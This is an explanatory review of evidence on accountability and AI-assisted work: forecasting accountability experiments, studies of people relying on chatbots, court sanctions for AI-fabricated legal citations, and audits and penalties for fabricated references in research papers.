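The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. By this measure, outcome accountability produced the most accurate group forecasts. For individual forecasters, the gap between outcome and process accountability was smaller, about 0.018, and it disappeared under another measure of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions and differed only on later ones, so a laboratory session of an hour or two could not have found the gap.

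Forecasters who answered for accuracy received accuracy scores about three times a month, while those who answered for process received monthly process scores and did not see their detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better feedback. Among people working alone, the process group also had a higher dropout rate (22%, compared with 14% in the outcome group).

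A comparison on a separate platform found a larger gap, with group forecasts scoring 0.411 for forecasters who had no accountability and 0.282 for outcome-accountable forecasters. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign people to the no-accountability group at random, and those forecasters received neither training nor feedback. The lack of feedback might explain the gap, but the lack of training probably does not, because an untrained group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.269.

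Process accountability was better at spreading knowledge. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading comments from people who were accountable for process, and about 85% of changes made the forecast more accurate, whichever group the comment came from. This would matter in a law firm where a supervising lawyer has to understand why a junior colleague cited a particular case. A junior who is accountable only for correct citations has less reason to explain that choice well.

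The process score resembles a process log, since both count things like links and clicks. Forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate in every group. Yet rewarding good process produced less accurate forecasts than rewarding accuracy did, so a measure that distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones can still be a poor one to reward.

Outcome accountability suits forecasting better than it suits checking citations. Chang and colleagues suggest that process accountability may work best where standard practices are more closely linked to results, as they are when a lawyer looks up a case. Forecasters also found out how every question turned out, whereas outcome accountability can teach a lawyer little about a false case unless somebody discovers it.

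### What the pooled results can support

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) is a meta-analysis combining the results of nine experiments, including the forecasting tournament and one of de Langhe's. Overall, outcome accountability did better by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 in its favor to 0.03 in favor of process accountability. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, and process accountability did better by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks.

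The second figure rests on three experiments in which people predicted how job applicants would perform on orderly tasks, judged interviews and thought of ideas for products. None involved looking anything up, so the figure may not apply to citation checking. If it did, it would be a strong argument for process rules. Two doctoral students specializing in nursing rated the complexity of the tasks, and results within both groups of experiments still varied far more than chance would explain. The narrow confidence interval around the overall result does not reflect that variation. It is about as wide as one would expect from a single experiment with 1,080 people, the total given for all nine experiments.

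The data also have problems. The paper's list of experiments includes one with no participants in the process group, and it gives the same group sizes for the forecasting tournament and an unrelated computer simulation. The numbers in the list add up to more than 1,080. The authors left out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because they could not obtain the means and standard deviations they needed. The paper includes one experiment from de Langhe, with 87 people, and classifies it as complex, so the meta-analysis does not independently test de Langhe's finding about simple tasks. It is reasonable to think complexity matters, but there is little basis for expecting an effect near 0.96 in a law firm.

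### Explaining one's reasoning and filling in a form

These results may not apply to disclosure rules. A disclosure rule is a form of process accountability, but declaring AI use is very different from what these experiments tested. Chang and colleagues describe a range of process accountability from tight to loose. Tight process accountability specifies each step of a job, as on an assembly line. Most laboratory experiments use the loose kind, in which people have to justify their judgments to an audience whose views they do not know and who will assess the quality of their reasons.

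People who expect to explain a decision have an incentive to look at the evidence before they make it and to think about what a critic might ask. Because they don't know what the audience believes, they can't simply say what it wants to hear. For example, a lawyer who cites 20 cases may expect the judge to pick one at the hearing and ask which passage supports the argument. The lawyer doesn't know which case the judge will pick, and so has a reason to read all 20.

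A declaration that AI helped to write paragraphs 20 to 30 creates no similar need, since it is equally true whether or not the lawyer read the cases. It may also give the recipient no reasoning to assess. A signature alone has the same limitation. When a clinician signs a draft that an AI system wrote, the signature can make the clinician responsible for the text, but it does not show why they thought the text was right.

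A form can come closer to a justification if it requires details that the lawyer could get only by checking. For each cited case, the lawyer might have to give the page that supports the argument and explain in a sentence how the facts differ from the client's. Someone would then have to read at least a random sample of the answers. The forecasting tournament needed about 11 raters for each justification, which few courts could afford for every brief.

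A written explanation is weaker evidence of checking now than it was during the tournament in 2014 and 2015. People generally had to write their own explanations then, but language models can now write plausible reasons as easily as plausible log entries. Live questions are more demanding because the author has to answer them without help, but they also take up the judge's time.

### Paying people to catch a chatbot's errors

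The newest experiments use generative AI, and most of their evidence on incentives concerns money. Dell'Acqua did not vary his recruiters' bonus, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared people with and without incentives. In three experiments with 1,372 people in total, they studied the adoption of an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". Participants solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot. Hidden prompts made the chatbot answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

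In the third experiment, 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Another 212 received neither incentives nor feedback. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with incentives and feedback rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, and not just more suspicious of AI.

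| Share of correct answers | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Pay and feedback did not prevent harm from wrong answers. People who received both still did about 19 percentage points worse when a chatbot that gave wrong answers was available than when they worked alone. People who received neither did about 12 points worse. The figures for working alone are less certain than the others because each person answered only one question alone.

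Shaw and Nave's design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and the difference matters for policy. People learned from the feedback when an answer was wrong, which gave them a reason to doubt the chatbot on the next problem. A penalty for false citations resembles the money, but courts rarely give authors such quick or complete feedback. A firm could provide it by planting errors in practice drafts and telling lawyers at once which ones they had missed.

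The rise from 20% to 42% also covers only problems on which people chose to open the chatbot, and those people may have differed between the groups. Checking was harder than looking up a citation because participants had to solve the problem themselves. When Shaw and Nave combined the three experiments, people with pay and feedback who consulted a chatbot that was wrong rejected its answer and found the right one 37.1% of the time, compared with 6.2% for people with a 30-second deadline. An employer who penalizes errors while shortening deadlines may cancel out much of the incentive to check.

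An author who doubts a citation can look it up or leave it out. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a related choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing if they declined.

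The stakes made people somewhat more careful. In the first experiment that used them, participants asked for AI advice on an average of 4.93 of six questions when there were stakes and 5.44 when there were none. The share of correct answers rose from 10% without stakes to 17% with them. In the next experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, it rose from 11% to 16%. In the last, where AI advice appeared automatically, it rose from 7% to 14%. People who faced the same stakes without AI did much better, answering 33% correctly in the first of these experiments and 27% in the second.

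People with AI rarely declined to answer, even when a wrong answer cost them money. Adding these stakes raised the share of questions they declined from 1% to 2%, from 2% to 8% and from 1% to 7% in the three experiments. Participants with both stakes and AI lost about six cents per question on average, so they would have done better to decline every question.

In the experiment that measured confidence, people who faced stakes reported average confidence of 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it. This suggests that penalties can only do so much, because a larger penalty makes checking worthwhile only to someone who thinks an error is reasonably likely, and these participants thought they were probably right. The same problem would affect a lawyer who has used a chatbot for months without noticing a false case. However, Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the AI would get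 wrong, so participants whose past experience with chatbots was good had some reason for their confidence. The stakes were also tiny compared with a court fine.

Money is only part of accountability, which also involves having to answer to somebody. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered an experiment that varies who is responsible for an AI tool's errors. Participants will use the tool to predict demand for products. Some will be told that they are responsible for its errors, and others that an outside analytics team is. The researchers will measure how far each person moves from an initial forecast toward the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignored the advice) to 1 (adopted it completely).

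A follow-up experiment will separate the effects of who takes the blame for errors, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. This could help distinguish the effect of a penalty from the effect of keeping a log. Each experiment is to have about 400 participants, and the trial is due to run until December 2027. It will mainly measure how much people rely on the AI, which doesn't establish whether they check it, because a participant who distrusts the tool can ignore its forecast without examining anything.

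## Court sanctions for invented legal authorities

Courts have punished people for false AI output since 2023. Judges publish their reasons, so their orders show in detail how output accountability works outside the laboratory. Lawyers can lose their licenses and clients, so the stakes are far higher than the 10 or 20 cents per answer in the chatbot experiments. The orders show much less about whether other lawyers now check their citations.

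### From signature to sanction

In American federal trial courts, the duty to check comes from Rule 11, whose wording Tennessee follows. Whoever signs a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented case can't support either claim. Appeals courts use similar rules and their inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process.

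The procedure starts when someone finds that a cited authority does not exist. The judge issues an order to show cause, which requires the author to explain why the court should not punish them. The author answers in writing or at a hearing, and the judge decides whether they broke the rule. The lightest consequence is a warning and the heaviest is losing the case. Between these, the judge can impose a fine, order the author to pay the opponent's legal fees or report them to the body that licenses lawyers.

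*Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023, was the first such case to attract wide attention. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin summarizes it in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Lawyers suing the airline Avianca over a personal injury used ChatGPT for research, and their brief cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

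### A 2026 order in detail

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief in a credit-reporting dispute. Chief Judge Elrod's order in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief attributed 15 of the quotations to real cases and one to an opponent's brief. It also said that a court had reversed a sanction when the court had actually upheld it. A lawyer who only confirmed that the cases exist would have missed nearly all of these errors, but searching the cases for the quoted words would have exposed the 15 quotations attributed to them.

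The court told the lawyer to explain "whether and how she verified" what the brief said. She answered that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges did not find this credible, and when they asked more questions, she named several legal databases. The court read those databases' summaries of the cases she had cited and found none of the invented wording. She admitted using AI only when the court asked directly, and she admitted using it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Since she never described any steps to verify the brief's factual assertions, the court concluded that she had taken none.

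False output started this inquiry, but most of the court's questions were about process. A record of checks made at the time would have been the natural answer to them. Lawyers may also find it hard to refuse such questions. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that when two lawyers in another appeal claimed their communications were privileged, the Sixth Circuit replied that questions about cite-checking procedures do not involve attorney-client privilege or protected work product.

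### Who finds the errors

Sometimes opposing counsel finds the invented cases and quotations. In *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, the defendants' lawyers found two nonexistent cases and one nonexistent quotation, and the court ordered the other side to explain. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, opposing counsel found 13 invented cases and eight real ones with invented quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. In other cases, judges find the errors. Charlotin's table doesn't record who found each error, so it can't show which is more common.

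Opponents have reasons to check citations, since a false one discredits the other side and may lead the court to make that side pay their legal fees. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, for filing an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were invented. But it refused to make him pay the opposing lawyers anything, because they had not alerted the court to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from its order to explain.

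LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests that this may be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fabrications. The decision is weak support for such a duty, because the opposing lawyers had also failed to submit a declaration of their fees, which was a separate reason to refuse them, and their clients still recovered the ordinary costs of the appeal. The ruling does make sense as an incentive. A lawyer who can recover fees only after spotting the error has a reason to check the other side's cases, which makes fabrications more likely to be caught. The drawback is that the client pays for the lawyer's time even if the lawyer reads 20 cases and all of them are genuine.

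Some false citations go undetected in court. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court warned a man who was representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained any invented material. Charlotin's own citation-checking software identified at least two fabrications in the brief.

### What the database counts

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a real problem. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone relied on material invented by generative AI. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call. An entry therefore doesn't have to involve a sanction, and false citations that no court discussed won't appear.

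The total rose from 912 in late January 2026 to 1,455 in mid-May and 2,184 on October 10, with 1,492 of those from the United States. By November 23 it had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the table in October and counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 through October 12.

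Britain has a similar mix. In a separate collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), the barrister Matthew Lee provisionally classifies 64% of entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors, and that some of the incidents are suspected or disputed.

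Most people in these databases face minor consequences. Of the 50 newest decisions in the January 2026 version of Charlotin's table, 28 involve people without lawyers, 21 involve lawyers and one involves a prosecutor, whom the court ordered to explain. The table below leaves out the prosecutor and places each of the other 49 decisions in one row.

| Outcome | People without lawyers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
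| Warning | 16 | 5 |
| Fine or order to pay costs | 3 | 2 |
| Referral to the bar | 0 | 2 |
| Order to inform clients or staff | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the case, such as a struck brief or dismissal | 3 | 3 |
| Order to explain, with no final outcome yet | 1 | 2 |
| Court refused to impose sanctions | 0 | 1 |
| No outcome recorded | 5 | 4 |

The leniency toward people without lawyers appears deliberate. New York's state judges were not imposing big fines on them either, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). One litigant there explained he had no access to specialized legal research. This leniency may be fair, but it leaves the largest group in the database with little to fear from a false citation.

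Most of the lawyers caught work alone or in small firms. For a Stanford review, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court*, Pfefferkorn read the orders in 114 American cases involving lawyers from June 2023 to October 2025 and looked up the size of each firm. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 50% were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. The lawyers at fault represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. The tool was identified in only 34 cases. ChatGPT featured in 18 and AI products from Westlaw, a legal research company, in six.

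These figures don't show that small firms are more careless. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would fill much of the list even if every lawyer made the same number of errors. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files. But the pattern does fit the idea that lawyers' incentive to check citations depends partly on how much effort checking takes. A lawyer who works alone has no assistant to look up 20 cases, while a large firm can assign someone to check them and correct the brief before a court sees it.

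### What a false citation costs

Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in only 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries, or 27%. The median figure was $3,000, and 69 were $5,000 or more. In the calculation for the 20-case brief, an author with a 10% chance of a catchable error and a 30% chance of detection would have to lose more than $13,300 if caught for checking to be worthwhile. A typical fine is far below that, so if sanctions make such an author check, they must do so mainly through other losses.

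Those losses can be large. Vaquill counted 116 lawyer entries with a professional sanction. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes *Heimkes*, in which the court required its order to be filed in every case where the lawyer appeared during the next 12 months. This adds to the penalty and makes further invented citations more likely to be caught, because judges and opponents in those cases would know to check the lawyer's citations.

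Even small fines can have further effects. A federal judge in California fined an attorney $1,001 for fake citations, according to *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (Mealey's, 2026). California lawyers must report most sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, and that requirement may matter more than the money.

In late 2025, the Oregon Court of Appeals charged $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation. Fixed rates are predictable, and they penalize 15 errors more than one. Charging more for quotations also makes sense, because invented quotations are harder to detect when the case is real. But the rates alone are too low to make checking financially worthwhile. If looking up a case costs $20 and a false citation has a 30% chance of being detected, a $500 charge makes checking worthwhile only when more than 13% of citations are false.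 At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the expected charge for skipping the check is about $10 per citation.

The highest figure in Vaquill's count, $110,204, also comes from Oregon, but from its federal court. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery, three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). At $500 per case and $1,000 per quotation, the fine would have been $15,500. The dollar figures in the database include the opponent's legal fees as well as fines, so they can grow with the length of the dispute as well as the number of errors.

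In *Reasonable or Overreach*, Artigliere and Hamilton (2025) question whether harsh sanctions are justified when the substantive harm is typically minimal, and want courts to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. Judges usually catch invented authorities before relying on them, at least in the cases that become public, but catching them takes time. The court in *Noland* said it spent excessive time trying to track them down in an otherwise straightforward appeal, and the Fifth Circuit searched three databases for summaries that would support the lawyer's story.

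### Candor after discovery

Judges often cite the author's later conduct as a reason for the penalty. In *Mata*, Castel based his finding of bad faith on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". Elrod wrote that the lawyer in *Fletcher* would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in *Lnu*. In *Couvrette*, the judge treated it as a cover-up to delete the fake cases but keep the legal claims they supported.

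These statements are better evidence than a comparison of fines, because a judge who writes that candor would have reduced the penalty is holding the rest of the case constant. Comparing fines across courts suggests that candor explains only part of the difference between them. The lawyer in *Noland* expressed remorse, and the court believed he had not intended to deceive it, but it fined him four times as much as the lawyer in *Fletcher*, whom the judges found evasive. The California court in *Noland* started from the range of $6,000 to $12,500 that earlier courts had charged for frivolous appeals, and chose what it called a conservative amount.

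Courts don't always punish a lack of candor heavily. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) concerned a former lawyer in a federal prosecutor's office who knowingly submitted a brief with invented quotations after failing to verify an AI draft. The court found that he had lacked candor and that serious sanctions would ordinarily be justified, but it issued only a public reprimand because of the professional consequences he had already suffered.

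Repeated false citations can matter more to a court than the initial error or the lawyer's excuse for it. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* included more false citations in his response to the order to explain and in a new brief. In February 2026 the judge imposed a sanction that ended the case (National Law Review, *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation*, 2026).

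When courts are lenient toward authors who admit errors after an order to explain, they encourage honesty but weaken the incentive to check for errors beforehand. Suppose a check costs $400, and an author would lose $20,000 after an evasive answer but only $3,000 after a prompt apology. With a 10% chance of an error and a 30% chance of detection, an author who skips the check expects to lose $600 if they plan to be evasive but only $90 if they plan to apologize, which is less than the check costs.

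Reducing sanctions only for people who correct an error before anybody notices it would reward late verification, while reducing them for any apology rewards only the apology. In *Lichfield v. Kubler* (July 2026), which Garner quotes in the ABA Journal, the Tenth Circuit told lawyers to correct such errors "explicitly and without prompting". To do that, they must first find the error, which usually means checking the brief after filing it.

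### Orders to change the process

Courts often respond to false output by regulating how the person who filed it works in future. In May 2026, in *Fuller v. Hyde School*, a forced-labor suit in Maine, Judge Stacey Neumann imposed no fine on a lawyer who had filed AI-generated citations without checking them. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that she ordered the lawyer to take a course on generative AI, submit proof of attendance, and create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat.

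Other judges have used sanctions to inform people besides the lawyer at fault. The California judge who imposed the $1,001 sanction also made the lawyer take a course and distribute the ruling to the firm's employees. In Pennsylvania, one of two lawyers responsible for at least eight false citations had to pay $4,000 to a legal aid organization, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

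Judging by the cockpit experiments, a course that shows lawyers typical errors is more promising than a memo telling employees to check everything.

New procedures are harder for a court to enforce than course attendance, which a certificate can prove. A judge has little way of knowing whether anyone follows the procedures until another false citation appears. In an earlier case, in June 2025, a magistrate judge found that the lawyer in *Fletcher* had acted recklessly but imposed no fine, trusting that she had learned the importance of diligence. She swore in a declaration that her firm had taken measures to reinforce professional standards, including discussions of diligence and candor. She filed the brief with the 16 invented quotations about three months later.

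### Whether sanctions make other lawyers check

Sanctions are supposed to deter people other than those sanctioned. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison suspected that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive in a post about Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). The lawyer in *Noland* told the court in 2025 that he had not known AI could invent authorities, and sanctions cannot deter lawyers who don't know that the error is possible.

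Liu and colleagues describe several judges who imposed heavier sanctions after finding that lighter ones had not deterred the conduct. But a judge sees only the lawyers whom the earlier sanctions failed to deter. If a fine led 500 other lawyers to check their citations, court records would not show it. Repeat offenders are also weak evidence that sanctions fail, because lawyers who learned from a first sanction do not reappear. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, and one of them had four within 30 days, which left little time for any sanction to change his habits.

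Cases and sanctions rose together for most of the period, but the use of AI and the scrutiny of filings also increased. In a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of law firms' summer associates reported using AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

In 2026 the number began to fall. Robert gives Charlotin's count as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace that would bring it to about 200. Some of the decline will disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, and at least 33 of those were decisions from before the fourth quarter. Courts also take time to respond. The order in *Fletcher* came about five months after the brief, so autumn decisions may concern spring filings.

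Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. Demir cites evidence against steady improvement from Liu and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release. But those tests stop in late 2025, and newer models with search do much better on Thai statutes. Another possibility is that the errors have become harder to see. Elrod observes that they are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which opponents and judges are less likely to notice than an invented case.

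Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a rough way to separate the effect of sanctions from that of better models. Both groups use many of the same chatbots, but lawyers face much heavier penalties. If those penalties had made lawyers much more careful, their share of the cases should have dropped. Lawyers accounted for about 42% of the cases involving either group when Pfefferkorn downloaded the American data in October 2025, and about 39% of those added over the next year, judging by Vaquill's count.

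The small drop shows little sign of a large deterrent effect, but it can't rule one out. Lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than other people's, which would hide it if lawyers had become more careful. The two counts also define lawyers slightly differently, and some of the added cases are older decisions. The comparison can detect only an effect that changed over the year. If *Mata* had already frightened most lawyers into checking, their share would have been low from the start.

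A better test would start with filings instead of court decisions. Researchers could randomly sample briefs from two similar courts, before and after one of them began imposing large fines, and look up every citation, whether or not anyone had complained about it. Better models would reduce errors in both courts, so a larger drop in the court with the fines would be evidence of deterrence. The researchers would also need to ask the lawyers whether they had used AI, because fines might persuade them to stop using it instead of checking its output. If invented cases became rarer but misdescribed ones did not, that would suggest that lawyers had begun to check that cases exist without reading them.

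Lawyers in the comparison court might also hear about a large fine and become more careful. Sending notices about recent sanctions to a random selection of lawyers would partly solve this problem, since any difference between those who received one and those who didn't would come from the notice. Citation-checking software makes both designs practical. Neither Pfefferkorn's review nor the counts from Charlotin's database includes such a comparison, and Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* still lists whether larger sanctions deter offenders as an open question. The article proposes that the federal judiciary publish aggregate figures on AI-related sanctions. Those figures would measure more reliably how often judges punish false citations, but measuring how many lawyers check their citations would also require a sample of ordinary filings.

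## Bans and rejections for invented references in research

Research papers are easier to audit than court filings because millions are free to read and their references follow standard formats. Researchers have checked more than 100 million references in papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. The evidence on court sanctions includes no comparable sample. The penalties also differ, since research venues reject papers or ban authors instead of fining them.

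### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv is an online archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, which are papers that have usually not yet been through peer review. Volunteer moderators screen submissions without reviewing them in depth. On May 14, 2026, the chair of its computer science section, Thomas Dietterich, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output. In a thread on X, Dietterich (2026) wrote that it applies to "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". The authors may not submit anything for a year. After that, arXiv will take a paper from them only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it.

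Authors may still use AI under arXiv's rule. Dietterich's examples of evidence of a violation are fabricated references and remarks that a chatbot left in the text, such as a note to replace illustrative data with real numbers. The Next Web points out that arXiv can therefore enforce the rule without proving that AI wrote a paper, which current detectors can't do reliably.

A detector still influences who gets caught, because Dietterich says arXiv uses a standard one to choose papers for closer scrutiny. He accepts that this step and the moderators may be biased. An author who pastes a fabricated reference into a paper they wrote themselves is probably less likely to be caught than one whose whole paper reads like AI output. Readers can also report papers. If moderators find evidence, a section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban, and authors can appeal.

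The offense is failing to check references, but arXiv's moderators infer that failure from the finished paper, much as judges infer it from a citation to a made-up case. A fabricated reference matters so much to arXiv because, as Dietterich told Nature, authors who skip such a simple check may have skipped others. In Holmström's terms, the reference is a signal of effort, from which moderators learn something about the experiments and proofs they have no time to examine.

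By July, arXiv was describing the penalty in somewhat milder terms. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. In some cases arXiv will then require peer-reviewed work, but it typically lifts this requirement after three such papers. Dietterich had not mentioned any end to the requirement in his announcement.

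### How many papers contain fabricated references

Two large audits found a steep rise that began around mid-2024, although they disagree about how common the problem is.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. Software looked up the identification numbers that most references carry, compared each record with its reference, and searched several databases for the title if the two didn't match. AI and human checks then removed false alarms. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

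In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched by title for 111 million references from arXiv, PubMed Central and the preprint archives bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). Some references matched nothing even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the excess above that earlier rate. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming that the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

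The two audits can be compared on PubMed Central. The librarian Aaron Tay gives the *Lancet* letter's figure for late 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At an average of about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly one reference in 7,600. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.27% is one in 370, about 20 times as high. The *Lancet* method counts only confirmed cases and misses fabricated references that have no identification number. Zhao and colleagues' method would also count the effect of any unrelated change since 2022 that made references harder to match. The evidence that fabricated references have increased is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how common they are.

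In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) screened 17,842 papers from three language technology conference series (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Their software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference whose title it couldn't match, and they searched for those references by hand. They confirmed fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the last conference they covered, 3.7% of papers were affected. The true number is probably higher, since they examined only references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' publisher.

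Existing safeguards caught few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who were not auditing reference lists at the time. Of the fabricated references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints they followed into journals, 85.3% remained after peer review. *Phantom references* (Russinovich, Kumar and Salem, 2026), which Badalova and Mayr cite, concerns references that survive review at leading conferences. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the published papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

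### Rejection without proof of AI use

The organizers of ACL 2026 rejected many submissions in which reviewers had found nonexistent references. They then found more than 100 accepted papers whose final versions cited nonexistent work. Software flagged the references, and senior organizers confirmed by hand that the works did not exist. ACL rejected all of these papers before publication and told their authors to resubmit through the normal process.

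ACL's rule comes closer than arXiv's to holding authors accountable only for the result. The organizers state that a nonexistent reference breaks their ethics policy whether a person or a language model invented it, so they don't need to establish how the authors worked. They also checked every accepted paper, which made them far more likely to catch invented references than if they had waited for complaints.

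According to the detection company GPTZero, the EMNLP 2026 conference planned to use the company's software to check every reference in every submission, and senior organizers would examine whatever it flagged. A paper with a single unverifiable reference could be rejected, and all of its authors could become ineligible for the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

The human step is essential because the software makes many mistakes. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 and found problems in the other 33, including wrong authors and nonexistent works.

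| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The test is small, and some errors came from extracting references from PDFs. But Sakai and colleagues got similar results. Of the papers in which their software flagged one reference, only 5.5% contained a fabricated one, so an organizer who rejected papers for a single flag would have been wrong about 19 times out of 20. Of the papers with four or more flags, 77% contained a fabricated reference.

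### Whether arXiv can punish enough people

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that the ban can work at arXiv's scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he notes that thousands of papers a year would qualify for the ban and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. He argues that authors will have little reason to stop if arXiv punishes only a few of them.

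Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points. If arXiv receives roughly 40,000 papers a month, as it did in September 2026, that increase is about 1,450 papers a month. Punishing 5% of them would mean more than 70 cases a month, each requiring a moderator, a section chair and perhaps an appeal.

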